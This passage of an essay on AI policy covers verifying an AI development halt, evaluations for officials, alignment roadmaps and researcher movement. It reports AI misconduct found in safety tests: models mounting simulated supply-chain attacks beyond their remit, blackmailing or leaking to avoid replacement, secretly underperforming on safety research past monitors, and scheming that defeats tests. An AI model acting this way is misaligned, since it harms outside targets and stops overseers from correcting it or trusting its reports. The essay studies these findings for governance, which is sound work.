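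Governments might not have to wait for these devices. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal tools don't exist yet but that physical access can often take their place. At worst, inspectors could make sure that the chips are switched off and stay off. A halt would therefore still be possible with poor devices, but people would lose the use of existing AI. Switching off known chips also wouldn't stop anyone from using hidden ones.

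### Inspectors and informants

Finding hidden chips depends partly on human inspectors. Under the draft agreement, a country would have 24 hours to admit them to a suspicious site, and might have to do so up to 20 times a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. A government might hesitate to use its veto because doing so would look suspicious. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it gives countries no right to refuse one.

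Insiders may be more useful. The draft offers asylum to informants and their families. Scher suggests copying an American financial regulator that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87% if 200 people work on the project, but less than 10% if only ten do.

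Real projects may leak less than this, because governments choose loyal staff and intimidate them. The Soviet Union kept a large biological weapons programme secret for years. But a hidden data centre requires builders, electricians and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them could inform on it. A few people developing a better algorithm don't need those extra workers, so fewer people could inform on them.

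### When better algorithms need less hardware

All these checks rely on dangerous AI requiring a lot of hardware, but researchers keep reducing the amount needed. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI paper, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found reductions by a factor of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, though it calls this method quite unreliable.

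Suppose training a dangerous model today would take 10^27 operations, or about four months on 100,000 H100s. The table shows when a smaller cluster could first train an equally capable model in four months.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Until 10,000 H100s are enough | Until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.1 years |

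Satellites can't reliably detect clusters of fewer than about 10,000 chips, and the draft agreement exempts clusters of fewer than 16 from monitoring. Limits on hardware might therefore hold for two to eight years unless research slows. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

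Small clusters may be less of a concern. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that algorithmic gains depend heavily on scale. A well-known estimate puts the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for very small training runs it may have been only about 20-fold. If that pattern holds, someone with a few hidden chips would benefit much less than a big lab. However, the small runs used about 10^16 operations, a hundred million times fewer than the draft's limit, so they are weak evidence about a cluster of 100 or 1,000 chips.

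The same study found that most of the gain came from a few large changes, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Inspectors could keep up with steady progress by lowering the limit every year, but a single discovery might make the limit obsolete before they heard about it.

### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Work on narrower uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal, and an international body would decide the difficult cases.

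Such a ban would be harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight is half the number at which monitoring would begin, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. But researchers need far more hardware to learn whether an idea still works in a large model, so inspectors would be more likely to catch those later experiments.

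They would also have relatively few people to watch. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate for the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI. His list of 28 possible measures includes interviews with researchers, AI programs that screen companies' code, and full-time auditors at former AI labs, similar to the resident inspectors American regulators have kept at nuclear plants since 1978. It also includes lie detectors, which scientists haven't shown to be reliable for screening staff. Some of these measures would intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, and Scher says some might prove undesirable on closer examination.

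Legal penalties might slow research more than inspections would. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, the eight years in the top row of the table would become 80, and the 2.1 years in the bottom row would become 21. Progress would probably slow by less, because the people who continued might be unusually capable or backed by a government.

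The length of halt people want determines which of these problems they must solve. Someone who wants a year or two for alignment research to catch up mostly needs to count and monitor chips. Someone who thinks alignment requires fifty years of sequential work needs a research ban that holds for decades, and the tools for verifying a research ban are the weakest.

AI systems that do research would be easy to copy, and smaller ones may run on ordinary computers, so a secret project would need fewer human experts who might reveal it. But governments could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could decently monitor people.

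### The off switch

If governments won't agree to a halt now, MIRI's fallback is to build the "off switch" that would let them impose one later. Barnett says this would require governments to track existing chips, keep chip-making in a few countries, pay for research on monitoring devices and make companies report what their systems can do. The United States and China would also start exchanging information. None of these steps would stop anyone from training a model. In their July 2026 statement, the lab employees asked the US government for help with something similar.

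The main argument for starting early is that secure chips take years to design and manufacture, while political positions can shift within days, as they did when the lab leaders came out in favor of slower development in September 2026. If an accident suddenly creates political will that fades within months, governments will have only the tools that engineers have already built.

Barnett also sorts the ways of losing the option by how easily people could reverse them. Governments can change their minds about admitting inspectors, and companies can lose political influence. Chips would be difficult to collect once they had spread widely, and making researchers forget a better algorithm would be almost impossible.

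A dangerous model is hard to take back once it has been trained. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but it can then run on a handful, and the files for a leading open model take up only about a terabyte. A government that deleted its copies would have no way to prove it. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, including any that could substantially help to build a more dangerous one. He admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and he takes this as a reason to act early.

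By that definition, it may already be late for the least demanding kind of halt. When Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, they wanted people to keep using existing models, which didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. If Amodei is right that AI systems now help build their successors, inspectors would have to monitor what the best models are doing as well as what companies are training, and to do so on much smaller clusters.

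## Technical work to inform governments and to use the time gained

Besides helping to verify a halt, technical researchers who favour one can provide the evidence officials need that it is necessary. If officials agree to a halt, researchers will also be needed to make use of the time. Much of this work is close to ordinary alignment research.

### Showing officials the danger

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers can also build a situation in which they suspect a model will misbehave and watch what it does. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute was following up real incidents in which AI systems had attacked outside targets when asked only to complete a cybersecurity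 test. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so nothing it did reached a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that block such attacks to see what Astra would attempt without them.

In a supply-chain attack, someone hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It typically wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented people to submit it. In some runs it argued with reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem. It often asked for permission first, but got only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as permission, even after noting that no human had written it.

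AISI then repeated the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, telling Astra more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. This gave officials evidence that the summer's incidents could not, because nobody can rerun a real incident with one instruction changed. It isn't obvious what they should conclude, since clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks, but a model that did thousands of such tasks a day would still attack somebody every day.

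OpenAI evidently knew of AISI's work before the public did, because its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a section on AISI's alignment evaluation, and AISI published its own account on 28 September. OpenAI released the model with its cyber safeguards switched on. The clearest effect of the test was therefore to prompt disclosure rather than restrain the company.

AISI's other recent test measured ability, using Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.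 No model had got through even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

AISI published the result on 1 December. A day later, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That advice is for possible victims, not OpenAI. It is sensible, since better defences help whoever the attacker is, but it means that alarming evidence can lead officials to adapt to a technology instead of stopping it. Campaigners for a halt need evidence of a danger that people can't adapt to, which is much harder to produce safely.

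### Staged failures and clean results

In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave models harmless business goals, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails. They then set up scenarios in which the company planned to replace the model or its new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer they tested sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar behaviour when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal. A member of the team later said they wanted something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026).

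If researchers design a test so that blackmail is the only way for a model to reach its goal, a sceptical official may reasonably ask how often that happens in a real office. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests but also proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own initiative. Researchers could then compare their prompts with the ones businesses write.

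AISI's tests are open to similar doubts. Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated, which the institute thinks could explain some of its behaviour. In the Zero Energy test, the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These caveats matter a great deal for judging whether a criminal could use the public version to break into a real company, but less for judging how fast AI is improving, since a model from earlier in the year failed the same test.

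Real incidents are a better answer to the objection that the evidence is artificial. Nobody staged the attacks of summer 2026, but that evidence came only after there were real victims. Researchers have also kept finding new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Good test results can also mislead officials. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack in AISI's simulations, though it had fewer runs. Even 50 runs without a completed attack would be compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, assuming the model behaves the same way outside the test, which it may not. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors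 mostly missed this.

### The roadmap that accompanies AI 2040

If governments agree to a slowdown, researchers will need a plan for it. The AI Futures Project published an alignment roadmap alongside *AI 2040*, in the form of rough notes. *AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the notes assume much less time than the scenario does. They are for what Greenblatt (2025) calls Plan C, with a lead of 1 to 12 months.

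The company wants to know when people can trust its AI systems to take over safety research. The roadmap treats this mainly as a problem of testing:

1. Make sure that tests reflect how the systems behave when nobody is testing them.
2. Build tests for the skills and the behaviour that the systems will need.
3. Train the systems until they pass, but keep some tests back to check that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

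Scheming is the main threat to the tests, because a scheming model will also try to pass them. Researchers can't easily collect schemers to study, so they would often have to use stand-ins. They might train a model to imitate a schemer, or use unusual training to make one start scheming by itself. They could also study behaviour that only has the same structure as scheming, such as a model expressing conservative views only when it is confident that the user is conservative. The roadmap's rough guess is that models that start scheming by themselves will provide half of the value of this research, structural analogies a third and trained imitations a sixth. Findings from imitations might not apply to real schemers at all.

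The most important skill to test is doing research whose quality is hard to check. Researchers could give a model only what people knew in 2005 and see whether its ideas about AI strategy look sensible today. They could also ask it to rediscover results that theorists have found but not published, or to design a rocket without trial flights and see whether it works. Training models on such tasks could make them more capable in general and make the danger arrive sooner. The roadmap accepts some of this risk because AI systems will need these skills before anyone can safely hand the work over to them.

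AI will probably speed up safety research less than it speeds up AI research as a whole, because safety work is harder to check. In one of the roadmap's estimates, the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up in AI research raised to the power of 0.6. When AI makes the labour of AI research 15 times as productive, safety research goes about five times as fast. This is a good argument for limiting capabilities during a slowdown, because without a limit, safety research could accelerate every year and still fall further behind.

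Plan A would give many more researchers many years to study AI systems of roughly human ability. It would also require companies to publish their methods, which should speed up safety research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage from the scenario in which developers have a standard procedure for training a model to be honest by 2038. Researchers would still have to discover that procedure. The *AI 2040* author concedes that making AI systems good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

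The roadmap also says that a company that catches a model scheming should tell the public and keep records good enough to convince a rival company or country that nobody staged the incident. Such evidence might help bring about Plan A. But the roadmap warns that a government might remain unconvinced, and that companies might keep using models that are probably scheming. So even a genuine failure may not be enough to change policy.

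### Should smarter people solve alignment?

Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to make people smarter, for instance by running copies of human brains on computers, and then leave alignment to the enhanced people. They think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, according to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy update.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about self-deception as well as difficulty. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their book, they compare today's researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell a real discovery from an idea that felt like one. Scientists can usually recover from such mistakes because an experiment eventually exposes them, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein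 would notice their own rationalisations, and would expect an idea to work only when it would.

Yudkowsky and Soares call it very uncertain whether the plan to enhance researchers would succeed, and they want people to explore other routes as well. The plan also depends on a halt, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to win a race against companies building unaligned AI.

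*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a halt would last long enough to produce large numbers of genetically enhanced people and have them do the research. Producing them would require artificial wombs, a nearly unlimited supply of eggs and sperm, and reliable editing of many genes at once. The paper estimates that these technologies are 15 to 30 years from wide use. The children would then need about 20 years to grow up and some further years to do the research, so the whole plan would take at least 40 to 50 years. If a halt has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 64% chance of lasting 45 years. At 5% a year, its chance of lasting that long is 10%.

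Enhancing adults would avoid the 20-year wait, but it is even less clear whether this can be done. The *AI 2040* roadmap puts more hope in emulating human brains on computers. It estimates, with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous budget, but a strict halt would forbid AI that powerful. A supporter of enhancement argues in a *FAQ* on reproductive genetics that nobody should be confident that general AI will arrive within 15 years. This has become harder to believe now that AI systems help to build their successors, although enhancement would not need this argument under a lasting halt.

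Waiting for enhanced researchers could also waste decades. In the earlier example of five steps in sequence, suppose enhanced researchers arrive after 45 years and work five times as fast as today's researchers.

| Length of halt | Today's researchers only | Enhanced researchers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 56% | 11% | 83% |
| 60 years | 71% | 87% | 99% |

If people had to choose one group, waiting would be better only if the halt lasted more than about 56 years. Using both groups is better at either length, unless the work of today's researchers does harm. Yudkowsky and Soares have reason to think it might, because people who wrongly believed they had a solution could end the halt too early. But governments could let today's researchers work on alignment without letting them decide when the halt ends.

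The 2025 article also argues that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Developers can copy an AI system, return it to an earlier state, inspect its internal workings and train it again. They can't do any of this with a person, and each experiment in raising a person takes about 20 years. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

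The two sides are partly imagining different projects. The article's author pictures up to ten million new people a year, perhaps with IQs above 300, and a society that comes to depend on their decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers somewhat smarter than the best scientists in history. The objection is much stronger against the larger project, but a small project might grow. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, by a supporter who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), assumes that everyone would have access to it, because restricting it would be impractical and hard to justify. Some of the enhanced people would then work on AI, and they would probably speed up theoretical research most, because it depends on difficult ideas. Inspectors would also find this research the hardest to detect. Regulation would speed up less, because it depends more on explanation and negotiation. Enhancement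 could therefore undermine the AI halt that it depends on.

The same supporter argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that enhancement would still probably lower the risk. Society would have less reason to build dangerous AI if millions of human geniuses were already curing diseases, and more people would be able to see the danger for themselves. Both effects are plausible but would take a generation to appear.

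### When could a halt end?

In its 2024 update, MIRI calls for a halt until humanity's understanding of AI has "drastically changed" and developers can keep AI systems away from malicious or careless people. Officials could not apply this condition as a rule. MIRI admits that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to continue, and notes that Soares has proposed human enhancement or brain emulation as an alternative. One advantage of that alternative is that success would be much easier to recognise.

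The October 2025 statement on superintelligence relies on scientific agreement and public support. But scientists can agree and still be wrong, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Plan A would need separate criteria for each stage. Astral Codex Ten points out that requiring a method that provably works for a superintelligence is a higher standard than requiring one that works for AI of top human ability.

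Whatever standard reviewers use, most of the proposals they review will be wrong. Suppose one proposed solution in 20 is sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the others. About a third of the approved proposals would be sound. To raise that share to 95%, reviewers could approve no more than about one in 400 of the unsound proposals.

One partial remedy would be to test the researchers' judgement as well as their proposals. Before each experiment, a team could publicly predict whether a training method will work. A team that was wrong 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of making 59 correct predictions in a row. Ruling out a 1% error rate with the same confidence would take 299 correct predictions in a row. Such a record would be some evidence of the ability that Yudkowsky and Soares think people lack, though it would come from systems weaker than the one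 that governments had to decide about.

Somebody would need to start developing such criteria long before governments wanted to end the halt. AI companies know their systems best but would profit from restarting. Thiergart wanted organisations outside the labs to do some of this work, and suggested that MIRI's older theoretical research could contribute. Government institutes such as AISI can design and run the tests, but they would also need theorists who can judge whether a result from today's systems is relevant to a superintelligence. A treaty would have to allow all this work. The *AI 2040* roadmap recommends training models to do research that is hard to check, but MIRI's draft agreement would ban that kind of work.

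### Which skills carry over

*Ways to buy time*, the 2022 follow-up to Larsen and colleagues' article, lists seven kinds of work that might delay dangerous AI. According to the follow-up, three of them have room for many talented people: demonstrating failures in current models, explaining the risks more concretely, and finding flaws in proposed solutions. All three are technical. Alignment researchers already know how to design an experiment and how a model might game it, and they have probably spent years finding flaws in their colleagues' ideas. They would need the same skills to judge whether a halt could safely end.

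Testing hacking ability also takes professional knowledge of computer security, and AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre when it built its harder simulated networks. Human enhancement requires skills even further from alignment research, such as genome editing. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, their appeal for collaborators, that they are not experts in the relevant biotechnology, and they ask scientists, funders and policymakers to contact them. Their reputation may help to bring such people together.

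Alignment researchers may overestimate how well they can explain their results to outsiders. Oliver Habryka complained in 2022 that people had distorted arguments about alignment to fit them into machine-learning papers, and had left readers confused about what makes AI safe. A researcher who simplifies her work for a minister will also be tempted to distort it. One commenter on *Ways to buy time* thought that about half of the activities it listed would do harm if done badly, and that the best way to do the rest was to join a safety or governance team at an AI lab. Government institutes have grown a lot since then. A researcher who is good at experiments but has no political contacts may now do more good at one of them, where officials are already waiting for the results, than by campaigning on her own.

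## What alignment research loses when pessimists leave

When an alignment researcher moves to governance, how much alignment research loses depends on how many other people can do her old work. The break-even rule assumed 600 interchangeable researchers. Technical AI safety has about that many people in total, but very few of them work on the problems that pessimists expect to decide the outcome.

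### People and money

The latest worldwide headcount dates from September 2025. Its author searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then looked at their websites and estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on AI safety. The totals were 620 people in technical work and 489 in everything else, including policy research, government bodies, forecasting and campaigning. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the non-technical side grew about fivefold in three years while the technical side doubled.

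Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of a Berkeley research centre counted about 18 technical staff there, where the author had listed ten, and noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. Academics who work on safety without calling it that were also missing. But the author had listed 25 people at a Cambridge institute, and someone who works there guessed that only a quarter of them should count.

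Organisations classed as advocacy employed only about 80 of the 489. A separate count of governance staff in the United States, based on job titles from websites and LinkedIn, found about 200 researchers and 56 advocates, which is the 3.6 to one ratio mentioned earlier. That ratio excludes technical researchers, and adding them would make it much more lopsided.

Funding has grown quickly since these counts. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving, and draws on public grant lists, job adverts and stated plans. Its figures add up to about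 $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because some funders give to others, and they don't separate technical work from governance. The 2026 total also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November hadn't published a list of its AI safety grants.

Lobbying for AI safety gets far less money. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, apparently the biggest safety group of its kind, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent over $100 million.

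Advocacy therefore has the fewest people, and if the most neglected work benefits most from another person, the next person adds most there. But advocacy may lack jobs rather than applicants. One reader of an appeal for advocacy funding had five or six years' experience in lobbying and advocacy, but had seen only one or two suitable openings in Britain in the past six to twelve months. Until donors pay for more posts, a researcher who becomes an advocate may take a job that an experienced lobbyist would have done better.

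Technical safety has plenty of beginners. Training fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the whole technical workforce of the year before. Employers struggle to find experienced researchers who can supervise them. Many people are waiting to take the place of a junior researcher who leaves, but a senior researcher who leaves could have trained several of them. Policy organisations also want experienced people who understand the technology, so they compete with technical safety employers for the same small group.

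### The few who work on superintelligence

In *PSA*, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) argue that almost nobody works directly on making superintelligent AI follow human values or instructions. *PSA* lists a few groups that do, including the Alignment Research Center, which is pursuing one of Paul Christiano's ideas, and parts of Google DeepMind. Much of the rest of the field tests what models can do, designs controls, studies how misalignment arises or works on policy. Many others align current models in the hope that these will help align later ones, and supporters of automated research would say that this is also work on superintelligence. Nguyen and Barnett don't call this division of labour a mistake, and neither works on alignment.

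If a researcher is one of only 20 people working on what she considers the real problem, then under the break-even rule, she would have to delay dangerous AI by three months over five years, instead of three days, to justify moving to governance.

The commenter on MIRI's 2024 announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and concluded that the field should put more of its effort into people who develop their own angles on the problem, preferably with different assumptions from those of earlier researchers. The commenter worried about the growing push towards policy and established research programmes, and feared that general hopelessness would put people off trying. The commenter thought this despair was premature, partly because conceptual progress can look like nothing until it arrives, as it did with Newton and Darwin.

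Twenty failed attempts prove little. Suppose each had an independent 5% chance of success. All 20 would still fail 36% of the time, or 77% of the time if they shared so many assumptions that they amounted to only five independent attempts. The record is also compatible with a 1% chance per attempt, or with none, so it doesn't justify optimism either. It mostly shows that another 20 attempts by people with different backgrounds would be informative.

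Another commenter thought that MIRI, by "giving up", had demoralised many young people who might have worked on the problem. Somebody replied that discouraging them would be right if the problem couldn't be solved, and that people should do what they think works rather than what might trick others into trying. The person who replied had also found MIRI's decision demoralising, but meant to keep trying to prevent a catastrophe. If MIRI did discourage newcomers, the overall effect was probably small, judging by the number of fellowship graduates, though nobody has counted how many of those graduates are trying anything original.

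### Agent foundations after MIRI

In 2024 MIRI closed its agent foundations team, which worked on the theory of idealised agents. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways. In the discussion of another MIRI update, a staff member said the leaders didn't have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed.

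That August Abram Demski, one of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had no funding yet. Talks about the team's future, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. A new network called AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several former members but got relatively little, and they seemed likely to apply for grants individually.

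The split might have been good for the theorists if someone had funded their work elsewhere. One supporter drafted an open letter against closing the team, but never published it. After talking to the members, he concluded that they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than working for an organisation that had lost hope in them. Another reader thought the research could attract donors who disliked MIRI's politics.

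A third reader was surprised that MIRI wouldn't even sponsor the work, since the benefit of a pause is what people do with the extra time. The reader argued that even if enhanced humans were going to finish solving alignment, they would want as much earlier research as possible. This seems right to me on cost, since funding a handful of theorists is cheap compared with what MIRI hopes a halt would achieve.

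According to the 2025 headcount, three small organisations employed about eight people in agent foundations, compared with about ten at MIRI before the closure. Of the 2,328 safety papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, only 27 were on agent foundations, while 657 were on interpretability. Theorists often publish elsewhere, so these paper counts understate their output.

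*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) traces the longer trend through a database of 323 events, such as new organisations, papers and grants. Work on foundations and strategy made up 67% of events from 2005 to 2013, but only 6% from 2024 to mid-2026. The share fell mainly because everything else grew. The number of foundations and strategy events barely changed, from six of nine in the first period to about five of 82 in the last. These counts also depend on which events the compiler collected.

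Departing pessimists probably did not cause much of this. Events in agent foundations became rare after 2021, three years before MIRI closed its team. The *Genealogy* attributes the decline to donors, who lost interest in theory that ignored large language models. But MIRI was already scaling back its research by the time events became rare, so its loss of hope may have contributed.

### Who is left to disagree

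If five of a field's ten researchers give alignment a 10% chance of success and the other five give it 60%, the average is 35%. If four of the pessimists then leave for governance, the field's average rises to about 52%, although nobody has changed their mind. An official who surveyed the field before and after would probably mistake the increase for progress.

Departures also affect who checks the field's results. Suppose the field picks three of its members at random to review each claim of progress. The last column shows how often all three would be optimists.

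| What happens | Average estimate | Chance that no reviewer is a pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 35% | 8% |
| Four pessimists leave | 52% | 50% |
| Four pessimists leave and four optimists join | 55% | 70% |
| Four optimists leave | 18% | 0% |

The third row may be the most realistic, because people are more likely to join a field if they expect it to succeed. But optimists leave too, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso did because he thought current methods would be enough. If more people left for his reason than for MIRI's, the remaining researchers would be too pessimistic.

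People who leave alignment research can still criticise it, but they may have less time to do so. Discussing the MIRI update, one reader complained that Nate Soares had written nothing about alignment on LessWrong for about six months, and that MIRI rarely engaged with informed sceptics. Another disagreed, citing MIRI's many published debates, and thought it should now prioritise policymakers, who have different questions. That may be the right priority for a campaign, but it leaves fewer people to examine the technical claims.

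OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team for controlling superintelligence, resigned in May, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is a complaint about OpenAI, not about the prospects of alignment research. He now works on alignment at Anthropic, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who also left, helped run the experiment on automated alignment research described earlier.

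The field therefore lost less than OpenAI did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, more clearly moved to governance, though even his team later published an alignment roadmap. The selection effect may still operate inside a company, because officials who ask OpenAI how its safety work is going hear from the people who stayed.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly. A researcher would have to survey the same people for several years, including those who had left, and ask each time what odds they give alignment and why they moved. The 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers was done at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the field became more hopeful because of new results or because pessimists left. There is also no public register of people who have left technical work for governance, and the total could plausibly be 20 or 200.

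### Can others take their place?

A pessimist who left might answer that she was adding little anyway. If MIRI was right that most of the field was working on the wrong problems and that its own research wouldn't succeed in time, almost nothing was lost when it left. The loss was also small if MIRI was wrong about which problems matter, because others were already working on the right ones. The loss is large only if MIRI chose the right problems and was wrong to think that nobody could solve them in time. The commenter who called for more original approaches held roughly that view of MIRI, but also suspected it of keeping some mistaken concepts.

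New researchers are arriving, some of them as worried as those who left. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a small alignment organisation, founded a nonprofit called Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reports that they did so because they think alignment is "not on track". They doubt that experiments at AI companies can show, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that it will be safe. *Sequent* (Irving, Alex HT and colleagues) describes a set of theoretical and experimental bets, any of which could fail. Pessimism about the field's progress led the founders to start a more ambitious research programme, whereas it had led MIRI to stop one.

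Funding for this kind of work has also increased. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous alignment research. It also gave $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. These mathematicians might bring the different assumptions that the commenter on MIRI's announcement wanted.

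Governments and companies are paying for alignment research too. UK AISI reports that its Alignment Project has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the institute has announced the first 60 grantees. Small funds for foundational research are also turning people away. According to Manifund, one fund for research on corrigibility (AI that accepts correction) gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

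So for most researchers who leave, somebody is probably willing to take over. It is much harder to say whether the replacement is as good, since applications and grants measure interest rather than results. The companies still have few people working on safety. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

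Researchers who leave may also be more useful in policy than the average newcomer, because they can explain the technical problem and answer objections. One participant in the MIRI discussion expected AI companies to send their best-qualified witnesses to any congressional hearing on a shutdown. A campaigner who had stopped following the research would be poorly prepared to face them. The same participant argued that MIRI's reputation among researchers also matters for making a halt work, because researchers who don't believe in the danger could move to a country that hasn't stopped. Technical credibility is therefore a good reason for some pessimists to go into policy, if they keep up with the field.

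Finally, researchers who leave for policy can come back. Experienced researchers say it takes one or two years to judge whether someone's research is good, and John Wentworth thinks people need to get through about five years of bad ideas before they have good ones. If he is right, a beginner who replaces a senior theorist in 2026 may not be as useful until 2031. A theorist who spent those years in policy would have some catching up to do, but if governments agreed to a halt in 2030, she could probably do useful research sooner than a beginner could.
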